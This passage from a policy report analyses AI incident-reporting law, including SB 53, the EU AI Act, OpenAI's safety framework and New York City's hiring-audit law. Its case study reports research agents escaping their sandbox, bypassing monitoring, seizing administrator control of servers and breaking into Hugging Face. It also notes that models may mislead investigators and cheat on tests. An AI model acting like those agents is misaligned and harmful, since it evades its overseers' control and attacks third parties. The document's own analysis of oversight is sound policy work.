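Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at the Governor's Office of Emergency Services, told a state Assembly hearing on 10 August that the break-in "did not meet the threshold" for a report under SB 53, according to Mission Local. OpenAI and the outside investigators published their full accounts 16 days later. Snow's view may still be correct, but he gave it before the evidence on deception was public.

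Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the committee that held the hearing, said it was unclear whether anyone was complying with SB 53. Outsiders can't easily check, because the law exempts incident reports from public records requests. The office must publish anonymised totals each year, starting in January 2027. A total of zero could mean that nothing serious happened, that the law's definition of an incident is too narrow or that companies are ignoring the law.

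The definition became narrower shortly before the bill passed. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025) lists the changes made to address opponents' concerns, including one that limited some categories of incident to those that result in harm. If the loss-of-control category had not required injury, it would have come much closer to covering the break-in. Developers could still have disputed whether OpenAI had lost control, since it could switch the agents off once it noticed them.

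Senator Scott Wiener believes that SB 1047, a stricter bill that Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024, would have covered the incident. Wiener wrote both SB 1047 and SB 53 and was running for Congress when he made the claim, so his reading isn't neutral. Newsom's office replied that SB 53 "was designed to be updated based on evolving threats and needs". That is only partly true of incident reporting, because SB 53 requires the state's technology department to recommend yearly updates to the definitions of a frontier model and a frontier developer, but not to the definition of a critical safety incident.

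### The European rule and the unreleased model

The EU's AI Act contains a broader duty. Article 55 requires providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk, meaning the most capable ones, to document serious incidents and report them "without undue delay" to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises these models. (Separate rules cover serious incidents involving high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants.) The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, a voluntary code that OpenAI signed in 2025, sets deadlines for an initial report:

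| Type of incident | Deadline after the provider learns of its model's involvement |
|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| Serious cybersecurity breach, including a cyberattack | 5 days |
| Death | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, fundamental rights, property or the environment | 15 days |

Under the code, a serious cyberattack is reportable even if nobody is injured. OpenAI linked its agents to the Hugging Face break-in on 20 July, so an initial report would have been due by 25 July.

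But the EU's rules may not cover the model that carried out most of the break-in, as The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* noted. The Act's duties fall on providers that place a model on the EU market, and Article 2 excludes research, testing and development before then. OpenAI never placed its research model on any market. California's law is better drafted on this point because it defines a frontier model by training compute and doesn't mention release.

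The Commission has two possible answers. Article 2 doesn't exclude "testing in real world conditions", and the agents did act in the real world, though OpenAI hadn't planned a test there. The stronger answer is that OpenAI was already selling access to GPT-5.6 Sol, which also took part. According to OpenAI's technical report, GPT-5.6 agents ran code on a Hugging Face server and copied some private data into a public dataset. If GPT-5.6 Sol was on the EU market in July, OpenAI can hardly call it a model still in development, even when it is running in a test.

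Anthropic had also disclosed break-outs, and by mid-October the Commission had asked both it and OpenAI how they contain and test their models, according to The Next Web's *EU investigates OpenAI and Anthropic over agent hacks, Euronews reports* (2026). Some lawyers argued that the Act's research exemption covered such testing. On 4 December Reuters, citing Bloomberg, reported that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of both companies as soon as that month.

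The Commission has had the power to fine providers of general-purpose models only since 2 August 2026, 12 days after OpenAI's announcement. OpenAI could therefore also argue that it can't be fined for events in July. But the Commission can now also fine a provider for giving an incorrect, incomplete or misleading answer to a formal request for information. A company could therefore be fined for what it tells the AI Office in December, even if Article 55 didn't require it to report anything in July.

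### Six days inside OpenAI

No authority published its own investigation, so the most detailed independent account came from people OpenAI invited in. Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety research organisation, spent six days at the company. OpenAI had planned for two days but asked them back twice after they found gaps in the data. They took no payment. OpenAI gave them about 1,300 transcripts of agents' activity and 1.2 million entries from the message board, and they spoke to nine researchers in some depth.

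The investigation's terms excluded the questions that matter most for enforcement. Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, lists among the exclusions the effectiveness of OpenAI's safeguards, the extent of the security compromise and the quality of the company's own investigation. The inquiry covered 26 June to 13 July, and the team concentrated on the last week of that period. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reported that OpenAI had asked for an analysis of that week only. The late-May sighting and the 19 July discovery therefore fell outside the inquiry. OpenAI could also redact non-public information, though the investigators said they had noted any redaction important to their conclusions.

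Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the policy group Encode AI, told Mission Local that what OpenAI knew, and when, was still an open question. OpenAI's technical report dates the main signals, but OpenAI is the only source for those dates. Wijk and colleagues didn't see the report before it came out and didn't check its claims. To prove that the company had ignored a warning, an authority would need the internal messages of the people who handled the 27 June alert, just as the case against Cruise needed the messages of the staff who prepared its reports.

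Even complete logs would have been hard to use. The transcripts recorded roughly when each agent started and stopped, but not when it took each action, so the investigators had to reconstruct the times. They couldn't read everything themselves, so they used AI agents for most of the analysis. They estimated the cost at about $400,000 in API credits, which OpenAI supplied free. That is around $300 per transcript.

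The analysis agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models in the attack. The agents made errors that the investigators missed for some time, and the investigators couldn't rule out that the model had misled them. The investigators, who had to use this arrangement, were its strongest critics. A state office that obtained the same logs under a reporting law would need $400,000 for each investigation of this size, or have to accept free analysis from the company it was investigating.

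### California's lawsuit and the price of publishing

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, opened an investigation after the break-in, and the state sued OpenAI on 16 November. It alleges that the attack was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards, according to the Los Angeles Times's *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public by building AI without safeguards* (2026).

OpenAI's publications supply much of the public evidence for that claim. To show that an event was foreseeable, a plaintiff needs to establish what the defendant knew beforehand. Hugging Face could prove that someone had broken in, and it had evidence pointing to OpenAI. But it could not have known that an OpenAI team had seen agents on the internet in May, or that on-call staff had let the evaluation continue in June. Outsiders learned both facts because OpenAI published them. Axios' *OpenAI saw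 warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) appeared on the same day as the technical report and drew on it.

Under Kaplow and Shavell's inequality, confessing makes sense when the chance of getting caught is high. OpenAI had little to gain by hiding that its agents had broken in, because Hugging Face had the address of one of OpenAI's servers and had already called the FBI. So the lawsuit probably won't discourage companies from admitting to an attack when the victim is likely to trace it.

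Silence about the history inside the company carries much less risk. After the lawsuit, another developer's lawyers could reasonably advise their client to confirm the attack but leave out the earlier warnings. They could also keep the investigation under legal privilege, which protects work done for a company's lawyers from disclosure. OpenAI's technical report mentions that outside lawyers had retained experts, including the security firm CrowdStrike, to assist them.

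California still had reason to sue, because a company that could escape liability by publishing a candid report would have less incentive to prevent the next attack. But the state is relying on evidence that its reporting law didn't require OpenAI to produce, which could discourage other companies from being as candid. A legal duty to disclose earlier warnings would reduce this problem, because secretive companies would have to disclose them too.

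Voluntary disclosure was already incomplete. Anthropic and Meta announced similar break-outs within days of OpenAI's, but according to Mission Local, OpenAI hadn't disclosed the May hijacking of a German website that Reuters later linked to its agents.

### When a near miss should be reportable

A near miss is an event that could have caused serious harm but didn't. If the law had required OpenAI to report near misses such as an agent escaping its sandbox, the company would have had one to report several weeks before the intrusion into Hugging Face began on 11 July. The table applies the New York and California deadlines to the dates in OpenAI's account.

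| What OpenAI had learned | Date | Due after 72 hours | Due after 15 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agents were exchanging messages and reaching the internet | About 26 May | 29 May | 10 June |
| An alert led to an evaluation whose agents were using the server to communicate | 27 June | 30 June | 12 July |
| Agents had administrator control of the server | 5 July | 8 July | 20 July |
| The agents had probably attacked Hugging Face | 20 July | 23 July | 4 August |

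Three reports would have been due before the intrusion under a 72-hour deadline, but only the first of them under a 15-day deadline. The length of the deadline hardly matters for the break-in itself, since OpenAI announced it after one day.

A report wouldn't necessarily have stopped anything. The emergency office may not have understood it, and OpenAI's own staff knew about the activity and let it continue. But the duty to report might still have helped, because someone at OpenAI would have had to write the report and someone senior would have had to approve it. The leaders who handled the server compromise on 5 July might then have known about the message board.

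Other industries have long experience with this kind of reporting. Wei and Heim (2025), in *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, studied incident reporting in nine safety-critical industries and discussed near misses as one of the design choices. To address the fear of self-incrimination, American aviation lets pilots and other workers report confidentially to NASA, which has no power to punish them. A person who reports an inadvertent violation within ten days can usually avoid a penalty for it, but the protection doesn't cover accidents or crimes.

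That model would fit an AI developer imperfectly. NASA can protect a pilot who reports a mistake by removing the name, because the pilot is one of thousands. There are so few frontier developers that a detailed report would often identify its author even without a name. A state could instead promise not to use a prompt near-miss report as evidence against the company that filed it, but could still prove the same facts from other records. With such a promise, California would give up some evidence in a case like this one, but it might have received a warning in May.

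The Office of Emergency Services has a fair objection to a wider reporting duty. A spokesperson told Mission Local that lawmakers never meant SB 53 to cover every security breach at an AI company. If a criminal steals an OpenAI employee's password, the theft is little evidence of how dangerous the company's models are, and hundreds of such reports could make an important one easy to miss. Near misses could also be very common. Arnold and Llerena cite a METR finding that models "routinely attempted to cheat" on its hardest tests.

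The law needs a trigger narrower than "cybersecurity incident" and broader than "bodily injury". It could require a report when a model gains access that its developer had tried to deny it. This would exclude stolen passwords and failed attempts, and it would have covered what OpenAI saw in May. It would still cover some trivial cases, such as an agent that reads one forbidden file. Arnold and Llerena suggest that developers could report lesser incidents in periodic batches and only the most severe ones quickly.

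### OpenAI's proposal and the power to ask questions

OpenAI asked California on 21 August to strengthen SB 53 by covering models in training or evaluation and requiring developers to monitor them for potential serious incidents, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*. OpenAI defined such incidents as conduct that "could bypass a third party's security controls" and expose that party's confidential data.

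This would clearly cover the attack on Hugging Face, and the word "could" leaves room for some near misses. But the definition is limited to third parties. On 5 July OpenAI found that agents had taken control of one of its own servers, which was the clearest warning it had before the attack. Under its proposal, OpenAI could argue that this was an internal matter. It could argue the same about 19 July, when agents gained administrator access to one of its research clusters. California could fix this by removing the words "third party".

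The explicit reference to training is useful, even though SB 53 already covers unreleased models. SB 53 defines a frontier model as one that a developer has trained with more than 10^26 operations, so a developer could argue that a model halfway through training doesn't yet qualify. That matters because OpenAI's first warning signs came from training runs.

A wider trigger would bring in more reports, but they could still be only a few lines long. Arnold and Llerena therefore want authorities to have investigative powers. In July they listed questions they thought an authority should be able to ask, including how hard the sandbox was to escape, how long OpenAI took to detect the breach and whether it had seen similar incidents before. OpenAI voluntarily answered many of these in August. Arnold and Llerena also recommend rulemaking powers, so that an agency can adjust the trigger as it learns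 which incidents matter.

The power to demand records seems the most valuable of the proposed remedies. Lawmakers can't foresee every kind of incident, and the Hugging Face break-in would have been hard to describe in a 2025 statute. With this power, an official who reads about an attack in the news can demand the logs whether or not the company considers the attack reportable. The official still needs enough staff and money to read them, as the METR and Redwood investigation showed.

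OpenAI made its request in the last days of California's legislative session. At a hearing in late October, the state's lawmakers were still calling for a "comprehensive" set of safeguards (Leathley, 2026, *California lawmakers call for 'comprehensive' slate of AI safeguards and regulations*). The New York and Illinois reporting duties that begin in January 2027 will shorten the deadline to 72 hours but keep the same four categories, so if the same break-in happened again, a developer could make the same argument for not reporting it. New York's new office can issue rules, though, and could use them to explain when a model counts as having deceived its developer.

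## OpenAI's safety framework under California's SB 53

SB 53 keeps incident reports confidential, but it requires large developers to publish their safety rules, follow them and release a report with each new model. Anyone can then compare the report with the rules. In February 2026, weeks after the law took effect, the watchdog group the Midas Project did this for a new OpenAI model and accused the company of breaking the law.

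### What developers must publish

The law calls a company's safety rules a frontier AI framework. According to the text in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), an entry in a database of AI laws, a framework must cover ten subjects. These include how the company decides whether a model could cause a catastrophe, chooses safeguards and manages the risks of using models internally. The company only has to describe how it "approaches" each subject, and the law sets no minimum standard for the safeguards.

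| Duty | Who must comply | Who can read the result |
|---|---|---|
| Publish a framework, follow it and review it every year | Large developers | Everyone, apart from redactions |
| Publish a transparency report with each new or substantially modified model | All frontier developers, though only large ones must summarise their risk assessments | Everyone, apart from redactions |
| Send summaries of any assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use, normally every three months | Large developers | The state's Office of Emergency Services |

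Under SB 53, a frontier developer is large if it and its affiliates had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year. Frontier developers may not make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, and large ones also may not make them about whether they follow their frameworks. If a company reports that it applied a safeguard when it didn't, the report itself is a violation, much as Cruise's incomplete crash reports were.

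Companies may redact trade secrets and security details, but they must explain each redaction as far as they safely can and keep the original text for five years. The law does not generally require them to keep the internal files behind these documents, but a company's own framework can. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) commits the company to documenting the reports sent to its Safety Advisory Group, a panel of OpenAI leaders that reviews safeguards, and the group's decisions and reasoning. Because SB 53 requires large developers to follow their frameworks, OpenAI may now be legally required to keep those files.

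### The dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex

OpenAI's framework sets two danger levels, High and Critical, for three kinds of ability: biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. A model is High in cybersecurity if it removes existing bottlenecks to large-scale hacking, for example by automating whole attacks on reasonably well-defended targets. The framework attaches several safeguards to that rating, some against people misusing the model and others against misalignment, meaning the model itself acts against its developer's intentions.

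On 5 February 2026 OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a model that writes software and can work on long tasks by itself. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, called it the company's first model to reach High in cybersecurity (Fortune, 2026). But in the safety report published with the model, the *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026), OpenAI wrote that it had no definitive evidence that the model was High. The model had passed the thresholds on all three of OpenAI's hacking tests, so the company couldn't rule it out and applied the rating as a precaution.

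The system card describes the safeguards against misuse at length. On misalignment, OpenAI reported that it had been monitoring its staff's use of its coding models for five months. But this monitoring happened after the fact, and OpenAI conceded that it wouldn't be adequate for a formal safeguards report on internal use. In a note, the company explained why it didn't think it needed such safeguards yet. It said it had "recently realized" that its framework was ambiguous, and that it had meant to require them only for models that combine High hacking ability with long-range autonomy. Long-range autonomy is the ability to carry out a long series of actions, such as a complete cyberattack, without human direction.

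*OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the Midas Project argued the framework required the safeguards as soon as OpenAI rated the model High. The group added that if the wording was unclear, OpenAI should have fixed it before the release. OpenAI replied that it was confident it had complied with SB 53, and that the model had not shown long-range autonomy in indirect tests or in the judgment of OpenAI's experts. Nathan Calvin of Encode AI also read the documents and wrote that the criteria didn't look ambiguous.

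### Which reading the text supports

The disputed passage is in a table. For High cybersecurity, the safeguards column lists security controls, protection against misuse, and a third item, "Require safeguards meeting High standard against misalignment". The third item applies to "large-scale internal deployment" and doesn't mention autonomy. The words "in conjunction with a Long-range Autonomy capability" appear one column to the left, in OpenAI's description of the risk.

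OpenAI can point to the phrase "risk-specific" guidelines in the heading of the safeguards column. If the safeguards are meant to address a particular risk that arises only in an autonomous model, a model without autonomy doesn't need them. Under the framework, staff are also supposed to choose safeguards by first working out how harm could plausibly happen.

But another part of the framework counts against OpenAI. It lists arguments the company could use to show it is safe from a misaligned model, and the first is that the model can't carry out tasks autonomously. That suggests OpenAI should have made this argument in a safeguards report, where its advisory group could test it, instead of using it as a reason not to write one. A separate entry on long-range autonomy calls for a misalignment report if a model is High in any category. Either side can cite that entry in its favor, since it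 could apply to every High model or only to autonomous ones.

The text therefore supports the Midas Project's reading, though not decisively. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, an outside summary of the 2025 version, lists misalignment safeguards as a consequence of a High cybersecurity rating but qualifies this with "probably". A court would probably find OpenAI's reading strained but possible.

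Even on its own reading, OpenAI needed good grounds for believing that the model lacked autonomy. The system card contains evidence both ways. OpenAI wrote that the hacking tests suggested "improved long-horizon autonomy", and US government testers saw the model make progress on difficult tasks over tens of hours. But the model solved none of the multi-stage attacks in one test by the security company Irregular. OpenAI admitted that it had no robust test for long-range autonomy. When it was uncertain about the model's hacking ability, it assumed the ability was there, but it didn't take the same precaution with autonomy.

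### What the attorney general has done

Only California's attorney general can seek penalties under SB 53. In February the office told Nolan that it couldn't confirm or deny an investigation, and no separate action over GPT-5.3-Codex has become public. The state's November lawsuit against OpenAI concerns the Hugging Face break-in and similar incidents. The title page of the California Attorney General's Office's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites the state's unfair competition and public nuisance laws but not SB 53, though the complaint goes on to allege that OpenAI broke its own internal policies and misled the public about its safeguards.

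The state is probably using older laws partly because they offer more remedies. SB 53 provides for fines, but the state is also asking for an injunction and for abatement, a court order to remove the danger. In the Cruise case, the loss of a permit mattered more than the fines, and SB 53 gives the attorney general no comparable power over a model.

The state also needed information that OpenAI hadn't published. The state alleges that OpenAI admitted to the attorney general's office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. But CyberScoop's *California sues OpenAI over AI agents' summer hacking spree* (2026) reported that the state also accuses the company of answering subpoenas with little more than public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages. These are one side's claims in a lawsuit, but if they are accurate, a company can publish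 everything SB 53 requires and officials may still not know how many failures it has had.

The break-in also revived the argument about the framework. The disputed table lists models bypassing sandboxing or monitoring as a risk, and OpenAI's agents did both in July. Some experts again questioned whether OpenAI had put in place its misalignment safeguards for internal use, according to Fortune's *AI safety experts say OpenAI's rogue models may mean the company has already blown past its own internal red lines* (2026). The models were different, so the break-in doesn't prove that OpenAI broke its rules in February. At that time, OpenAI's monitoring of internal use could only find problems afterwards. For its later Astra model, the company announced monitoring of all agents, including those in training and testing, with a security response that can interrupt dangerous activity.

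### Rules that are hard to break

A company that writes its own rules can make violations harder to prove by keeping the rules vague. The Midas Project could accuse OpenAI of a violation partly because OpenAI's framework was fairly specific. If OpenAI had promised only "appropriate safeguards for highly capable models", the Midas Project would have had nothing definite to compare with the system card.

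A numerical limit is easier to check. In August 2025, before SB 53 took effect, xAI published a framework that barred the release of any model that lied more than half the time on a test called MASK. A week later, according to Gallagher's Midas Project article *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, it released a coding model that scored 71.9%. Outsiders could see the apparent breach at once, but xAI replied that the limit didn't apply to a coding model, an exception it had not written down.

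Anthropic divided its commitments between two documents. In its Responsible Scaling Policy, it had promised to pause development if it couldn't meet certain safety thresholds. Just before SB 53 took effect, it published a separate and much thinner Frontier Compliance Framework to satisfy the law. In February 2026 it released a third version of the older policy, without the promise to pause. Gallagher argues that Anthropic's detailed commitments are now voluntary and its binding ones vague. Because of the split, outsiders can prove a legal violation only against the compliance framework, which is the weaker document. Such a split can reasonably be defended, because a company that faces penalties for missing an ambitious target may stop publishing them.

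Holden Karnofsky, who helped design Anthropic's original policy, gave a different reason for dropping the pause. He said the old rules had created "an enormous amount of pressure to declare our systems lack relevant capabilities", though he didn't think Anthropic had given in to it. SB 53 could create similar pressure. OpenAI rated its model High when it could have argued that the evidence was inconclusive, and this exposed it to an accusation it would have avoided with a lower rating.

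Companies also decide when some of the duties apply. A developer must publish a transparency report when it substantially modifies a model, but its own framework explains what counts as a substantial change. On 12 February 2026 Google released an updated version of Deep Think, a mode of its Gemini 3 model. It scored 84.6% on a reasoning test where Gemini 3 Pro had scored 31.1%. Google told the Midas Project that its existing evaluations of Gemini 3 Pro applied, and later added that it had run further safety tests. A week after the update, it released Gemini 3.1 Pro with a separate model card. Gallagher suspects that Deep Think had already been running on the new model, which would mean that users had a new frontier model for seven days before Google published its safety report.

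A company that makes a material change to its framework has 30 days under SB 53 to publish the change and a justification, so for up to a month outsiders may compare a release with rules that no longer apply. If OpenAI's note of 5 February was a material change rather than a clarification, the company had until 7 March to publish a revised framework.

According to Gallagher, the policy writer Dean Ball argues that this flexibility is a strength because AI is changing too quickly for officials to write good technical standards. That is a fair reason not to list safeguards in a statute. But the state could let companies choose their safeguards and still insist on precise wording, for example by requiring companies to specify in their frameworks which test result triggers which safeguard.

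### What a violation costs

A large developer faces a penalty of up to $1 million per violation, depending on severity, if it breaks its framework, makes a prohibited false statement, or fails to publish a required document or report an incident. An earlier draft of the bill allowed up to $10 million. Winshell (2025), in *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line*, reported that lawmakers weakened the bill after the technology industry lobbied them. The penalty clause names only large developers, so a smaller developer that lies about catastrophic risk breaks the law but faces no fine under it.

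The law also has a good-faith exception for false statements that the company made honestly and that were reasonable in the circumstances. The exception covers only statements. If OpenAI honestly misread its framework, its claim to have complied might be protected, but failing to apply a required safeguard would still be a violation.

The cap of $1 million per violation is very low for companies of this size. Even a developer that barely counts as large has revenue of about $1.4 million a day. If a new model would earn $10 million a week in profit, and adding the missing safeguards would delay it by four weeks, releasing it without them would gain the company $40 million. Even if punishment were certain, the penalty for one violation would offset only a fortieth of that gain, so the deterrence condition would not be met. The law doesn't explain how to count violations. If a court counted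 each of the 28 days as a separate violation, the maximum penalty would rise to $28 million, and the expected penalty would be $7 million if the chance of being penalized were 25%.

But a company rarely has to choose between breaking its framework and delaying a model, because it can rewrite the framework before the release. Tyler Johnston, who founded the Midas Project, said SB 53 requires a company to adopt a plan of its choice, which it can change as needed but must not violate or lie about. Since rewriting a document is easy, a $1 million penalty and some bad publicity may be enough to make companies change their rules instead of openly breaking them, but they are far too little to make companies build expensive safeguards. The public still gains something, because a company that weakens its framework has to publish the change and defend it.

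### What employees can reveal

Outsiders can't tell from a system card whether a company left out a test or ignored its own experts. Employees may know, and SB 53 protects those who report it if they are responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. They must have reasonable cause to believe either that the company's activities pose a specific and substantial danger of catastrophe, or that it has violated SB 53's rules for frontier developers. A covered engineer who knows the company skipped a safeguard its framework requires can therefore report this to the attorney general, even if nobody has been harmed.

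Large developers must also provide an internal channel for anonymous reports and update the person who made the report every month. An employee who sues over retaliation needs to show that the report probably contributed to it. The company then has to prove, by the higher standard of clear and convincing evidence, that it would have acted the same way anyway. This helps the employee, because the company holds most of the evidence about why it dismissed someone.

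SB 53 protects covered employees who speak to the attorney general, federal authorities, their superiors or certain colleagues with power to investigate. It doesn't protect disclosures to journalists, outside evaluators or the Office of Emergency Services, which receives the incident reports. A separate California law protects employees more generally when they report violations, and SB 53 leaves it in place.

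A dispute at OpenAI shows why the list matters. On 9 October 2026, the company announced that it had dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for what it called a "breach of trust" (Associated Press, *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*, 2026). OpenAI said an investigation had found that they broke its policies on sensitive information, and that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". The researchers dispute this and accuse the company of putting its own interests before safety. Korbak reported being told that the problem was the manner of communicating with METR, the nonprofit that helped investigate the Hugging Face break-in, and replied that talking to METR was part of the job. In a letter, the three said they feared that OpenAI's messages about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement on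 safety.

The public evidence doesn't settle which account is right. If the researchers lost their jobs over what they told METR, SB 53's whistleblower section probably wouldn't protect those conversations, because METR is a private organisation. They would have a stronger claim if they had also reported a catastrophic danger or a violation to their superiors and could show that this contributed to their dismissals. Companies have legitimate reasons to control confidential information, but outside evaluators depend on staff speaking to them frankly, and other employees may now be more careful about what they tell METR.

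### SB 813 and independent assessment

California has since passed two laws on outside assessment, SB 813 and its companion, AB 1405. The legislature approved SB 813 on 31 August 2026, according to MLex's *California legislature approves bill to assess AI safety risks* (2026). Governor Newsom signed both bills on 9 September, as StateScoop's *Newsom signs legislation establishing framework for third party AI auditors* (2026) reported. Later that month he ordered state agencies to develop new AI safety rules, reviving parts of the bill vetoed in 2024, according to LAist's *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026).

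SB 813 sets criteria for designating independent organisations that can assess AI models. AB 1405 requires the state to set up a register of AI auditors by January 2029, and from then on only registered auditors may carry out the audits the bill covers. These audits assess the internal controls, processes or systems that a company needs to comply with state law. The Business Software Alliance, a trade group, objected that California was creating its own auditing regime while national and international standards were still developing, according to Xinhua's *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026). OpenAI supported both bills.

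SB 53 only requires large developers to describe how they use outside assessors, while Illinois's law requires major frontier developers to have an independent audit every year. An auditor with access to OpenAI's files could have checked the company's evidence on autonomy and whether the Safety Advisory Group had considered misalignment before OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex. The auditor would still have had to decide what the disputed table required. Gallagher similarly argues that Anthropic's compliance framework would probably pass an audit because it requires so little.

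## New York City's audit law for hiring software

Since July 2023, New York City has required employers to get independent audits of some hiring software and publish the results. Anyone can therefore check whether an audit is missing, but a missing audit is weak evidence of a violation, because each employer decides for itself whether the law covers its software.

### What Local Law 144 requires

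The City Council passed Local Law 144 in November 2021. It applies to automated employment decision tools, meaning software that uses machine learning, statistics or similar techniques to score, rank, classify or recommend people for a job or a promotion. A program that ranks CVs is a typical example. The City of New York's *Local Law 144 of 2021, Automated Employment Decision Tools* (2021), which includes the implementing rule, gives employers three main duties.

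| Duty | Details |
|---|---|
| Bias audit | An independent auditor must have tested the tool within the past year. The auditor can't have helped to develop it or have a financial interest in the employer or the vendor. |
| Public summary | The employer must post the results on its website before using the tool and leave them there for at least six months after last using it. |
| Notice | The employer must tell applicants who live in the city about the tool, and what it assesses, at least ten business days beforehand. It can do this on its website, in the job posting, or by post or email. |

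The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection (DCWP) enforces the law and takes complaints online, according to DCWP's *Automated Employment Decision Tools (AEDT)*. The fine is up to $500 for a first violation and between $500 and $1,500 for each later one. Each day of use counts as a separate violation. An employer that used one tool for a year without an audit could owe up to $546,500, plus fines for missing notices.

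### How the impact ratio works

The audit compares how often the tool selects people from different groups. A group's selection rate is the share of its applicants that the tool selects. Its impact ratio is its selection rate divided by that of the group with the highest rate. If a tool selects 40 of 100 women and 50 of 100 men, the impact ratio for women is 0.40 / 0.50 = 0.8.

The auditor must calculate the ratio by sex, by race or ethnicity, and for combinations of the two. In one of the city's own worked examples, the lowest ratio is 0.98 by sex and 0.84 by race, but 0.79 for Native American women. The tool selected seven of the 17 applicants in that group, and selecting one more would have raised the ratio to 0.90. Because ratios for small groups are so unstable, an auditor may leave out any group that makes up less than 2% of the data, but the audit then gives no ratio for those groups.

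Some tools give scores instead of selecting people. For these, the auditor compares the share of each group that scores above the median for all applicants. This can miss bias at the top of the ranking. If half the men and half the women score above the median, the ratio of the two shares is 1.0, even if the employer interviews only the top 10% and all of them are men.

Under the four-fifths rule, a rule of thumb in federal discrimination law, a ratio below 0.8 is a sign of possible discrimination. Local Law 144 sets no minimum. An employer can publish a ratio of 0.3, keep using the tool and still comply with the law, although other discrimination laws still apply. The law creates a record and leaves it to job seekers, lawyers and federal officials to act on it.

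### Who decides whether the law applies

The law covers a tool only if the employer uses it "to substantially assist or replace discretionary decision making". Under the city's rule, that means relying on the tool's output alone, giving it more weight than any other criterion, or using it to overrule conclusions reached in other ways.

If an employer gives a software score 40% of the weight in its decision, an interview 30% and references 30%, the law applies because the score outweighs each of the other factors. If all three count equally, the law doesn't apply, although the software is the same and may be just as biased. Many hiring managers don't use numerical weights at all, so even the employer may not know whether the law applies.

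The rule is somewhat stricter than the law firm Fisher Phillips suggests in *New York Lawmakers Aim to Close Loopholes*, which says employers are outside the law as long as human managers play the predominant role. In one of the rule's examples, an employer needs an audit even though its tool only screens CVs at an early stage. So if software rejects 900 of 1,000 applicants before anyone reads their CVs, the employer needs an audit even if a manager chooses among the other 100.

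But neither the law nor the rule requires an employer to write down why it considers its tool exempt. To prove that the employer was wrong, an official would need evidence of how its managers made decisions, and the company holds most of that evidence. Registers of AI systems can have the same weakness if developers assess their own exemptions.

### The search of 391 employers

A few months after enforcement began, *Null Compliance* (Wright et al., 2024) measured how many employers had published anything. The researchers recruited 155 Cornell University students to search as job seekers would, spending up to 30 minutes per employer on its website and its LinkedIn and Indeed pages. The researchers then checked the students' findings and emailed the employers to ask about anything the students had missed.

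| | Employers | Published an audit | Published a notice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Job openings in the city | 267 | 14 | 12 |
| No openings in the city at the time | 124 | 4 | 1 |
| Total | 391 | 18 | 13 |

Most of the employers came from a list of firms that had hired Cornell graduates, so the results may not hold for shops or warehouses. The students didn't submit applications, so they would have missed any notices that employers sent by email. That doesn't explain the missing audits, because employers must post those online.

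Wright and colleagues found no audit for the other 373 employers, but they didn't accuse any of them of a violation. Some may have used no hiring software, or used it in a way that the law doesn't cover. Others may have broken the law because they hadn't heard of it, were still looking for an auditor or wanted to hide a bad result. A few may have posted an audit where the students couldn't find it. Wright and colleagues use the term "null compliance" for this situation, in which researchers can't tell these cases apart from outside and so can't count the employers that broke the law.

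The researchers couldn't settle the matter by asking the employers. Only 26 replied, and 23 of them said the law didn't apply to them, a claim the researchers couldn't check. One company said it used such tools elsewhere but not for jobs in New York City. Another had published an audit with a disclaimer that its tool wasn't covered by the law.

The number of audits has grown slowly since then. Gerchick and colleagues (2025) collected every audit report they could find up to early November 2024. They found 44, which included audits for only about 2% of Fortune 500 companies.

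### Why an employer might hide an audit

The published audits look suspiciously good. Only nine of the 386 impact ratios that Wright and colleagues collected were below 0.8. In a companion study, auditors said that many tools on the market, perhaps most, fall below that level. Several also said they had clients who paid for an audit of a covered tool and then declined to post the results.

An employer has a financial reason to hide a bad audit. A published ratio of 0.6 is useful evidence for a rejected applicant's lawyer or for the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, the federal agency that handles job discrimination. Suppose an employer expects publishing the audit to cost it $200,000 in legal claims on average. Even if the city would impose the maximum fine of $546,500 for a year's use, hiding the audit saves money on average unless the chance of getting caught is above 37%.

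Wright and colleagues found one possible case. An employer had published an audit with ratios below 0.8 for two groups, then removed it before the students began searching in late October 2023. The researchers suggested that the employer might have stopped using the tool in New York. Even then, the removal came too early if the employer had used the tool after enforcement began on 5 July, because the rule requires the summary to stay up for six months after the last use. But the employer could also have decided that the law had never covered its tool, in which case it was free to take the audit down. The employer didn't answer the researchers' questions, and the audit's contents are known only because other people had archived it.

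### What the State Comptroller found

In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, who audits public agencies, published a review of DCWP's enforcement between July 2023 and June 2025. DCWP had checked 32 companies and identified one problem. The Comptroller's staff checked the same companies and identified at least 17 potential violations, according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). The potential violations concerned audit quality, auditor independence, data and methods, and how companies posted the results. No tribunal has ruled on them, and one company may account for several.

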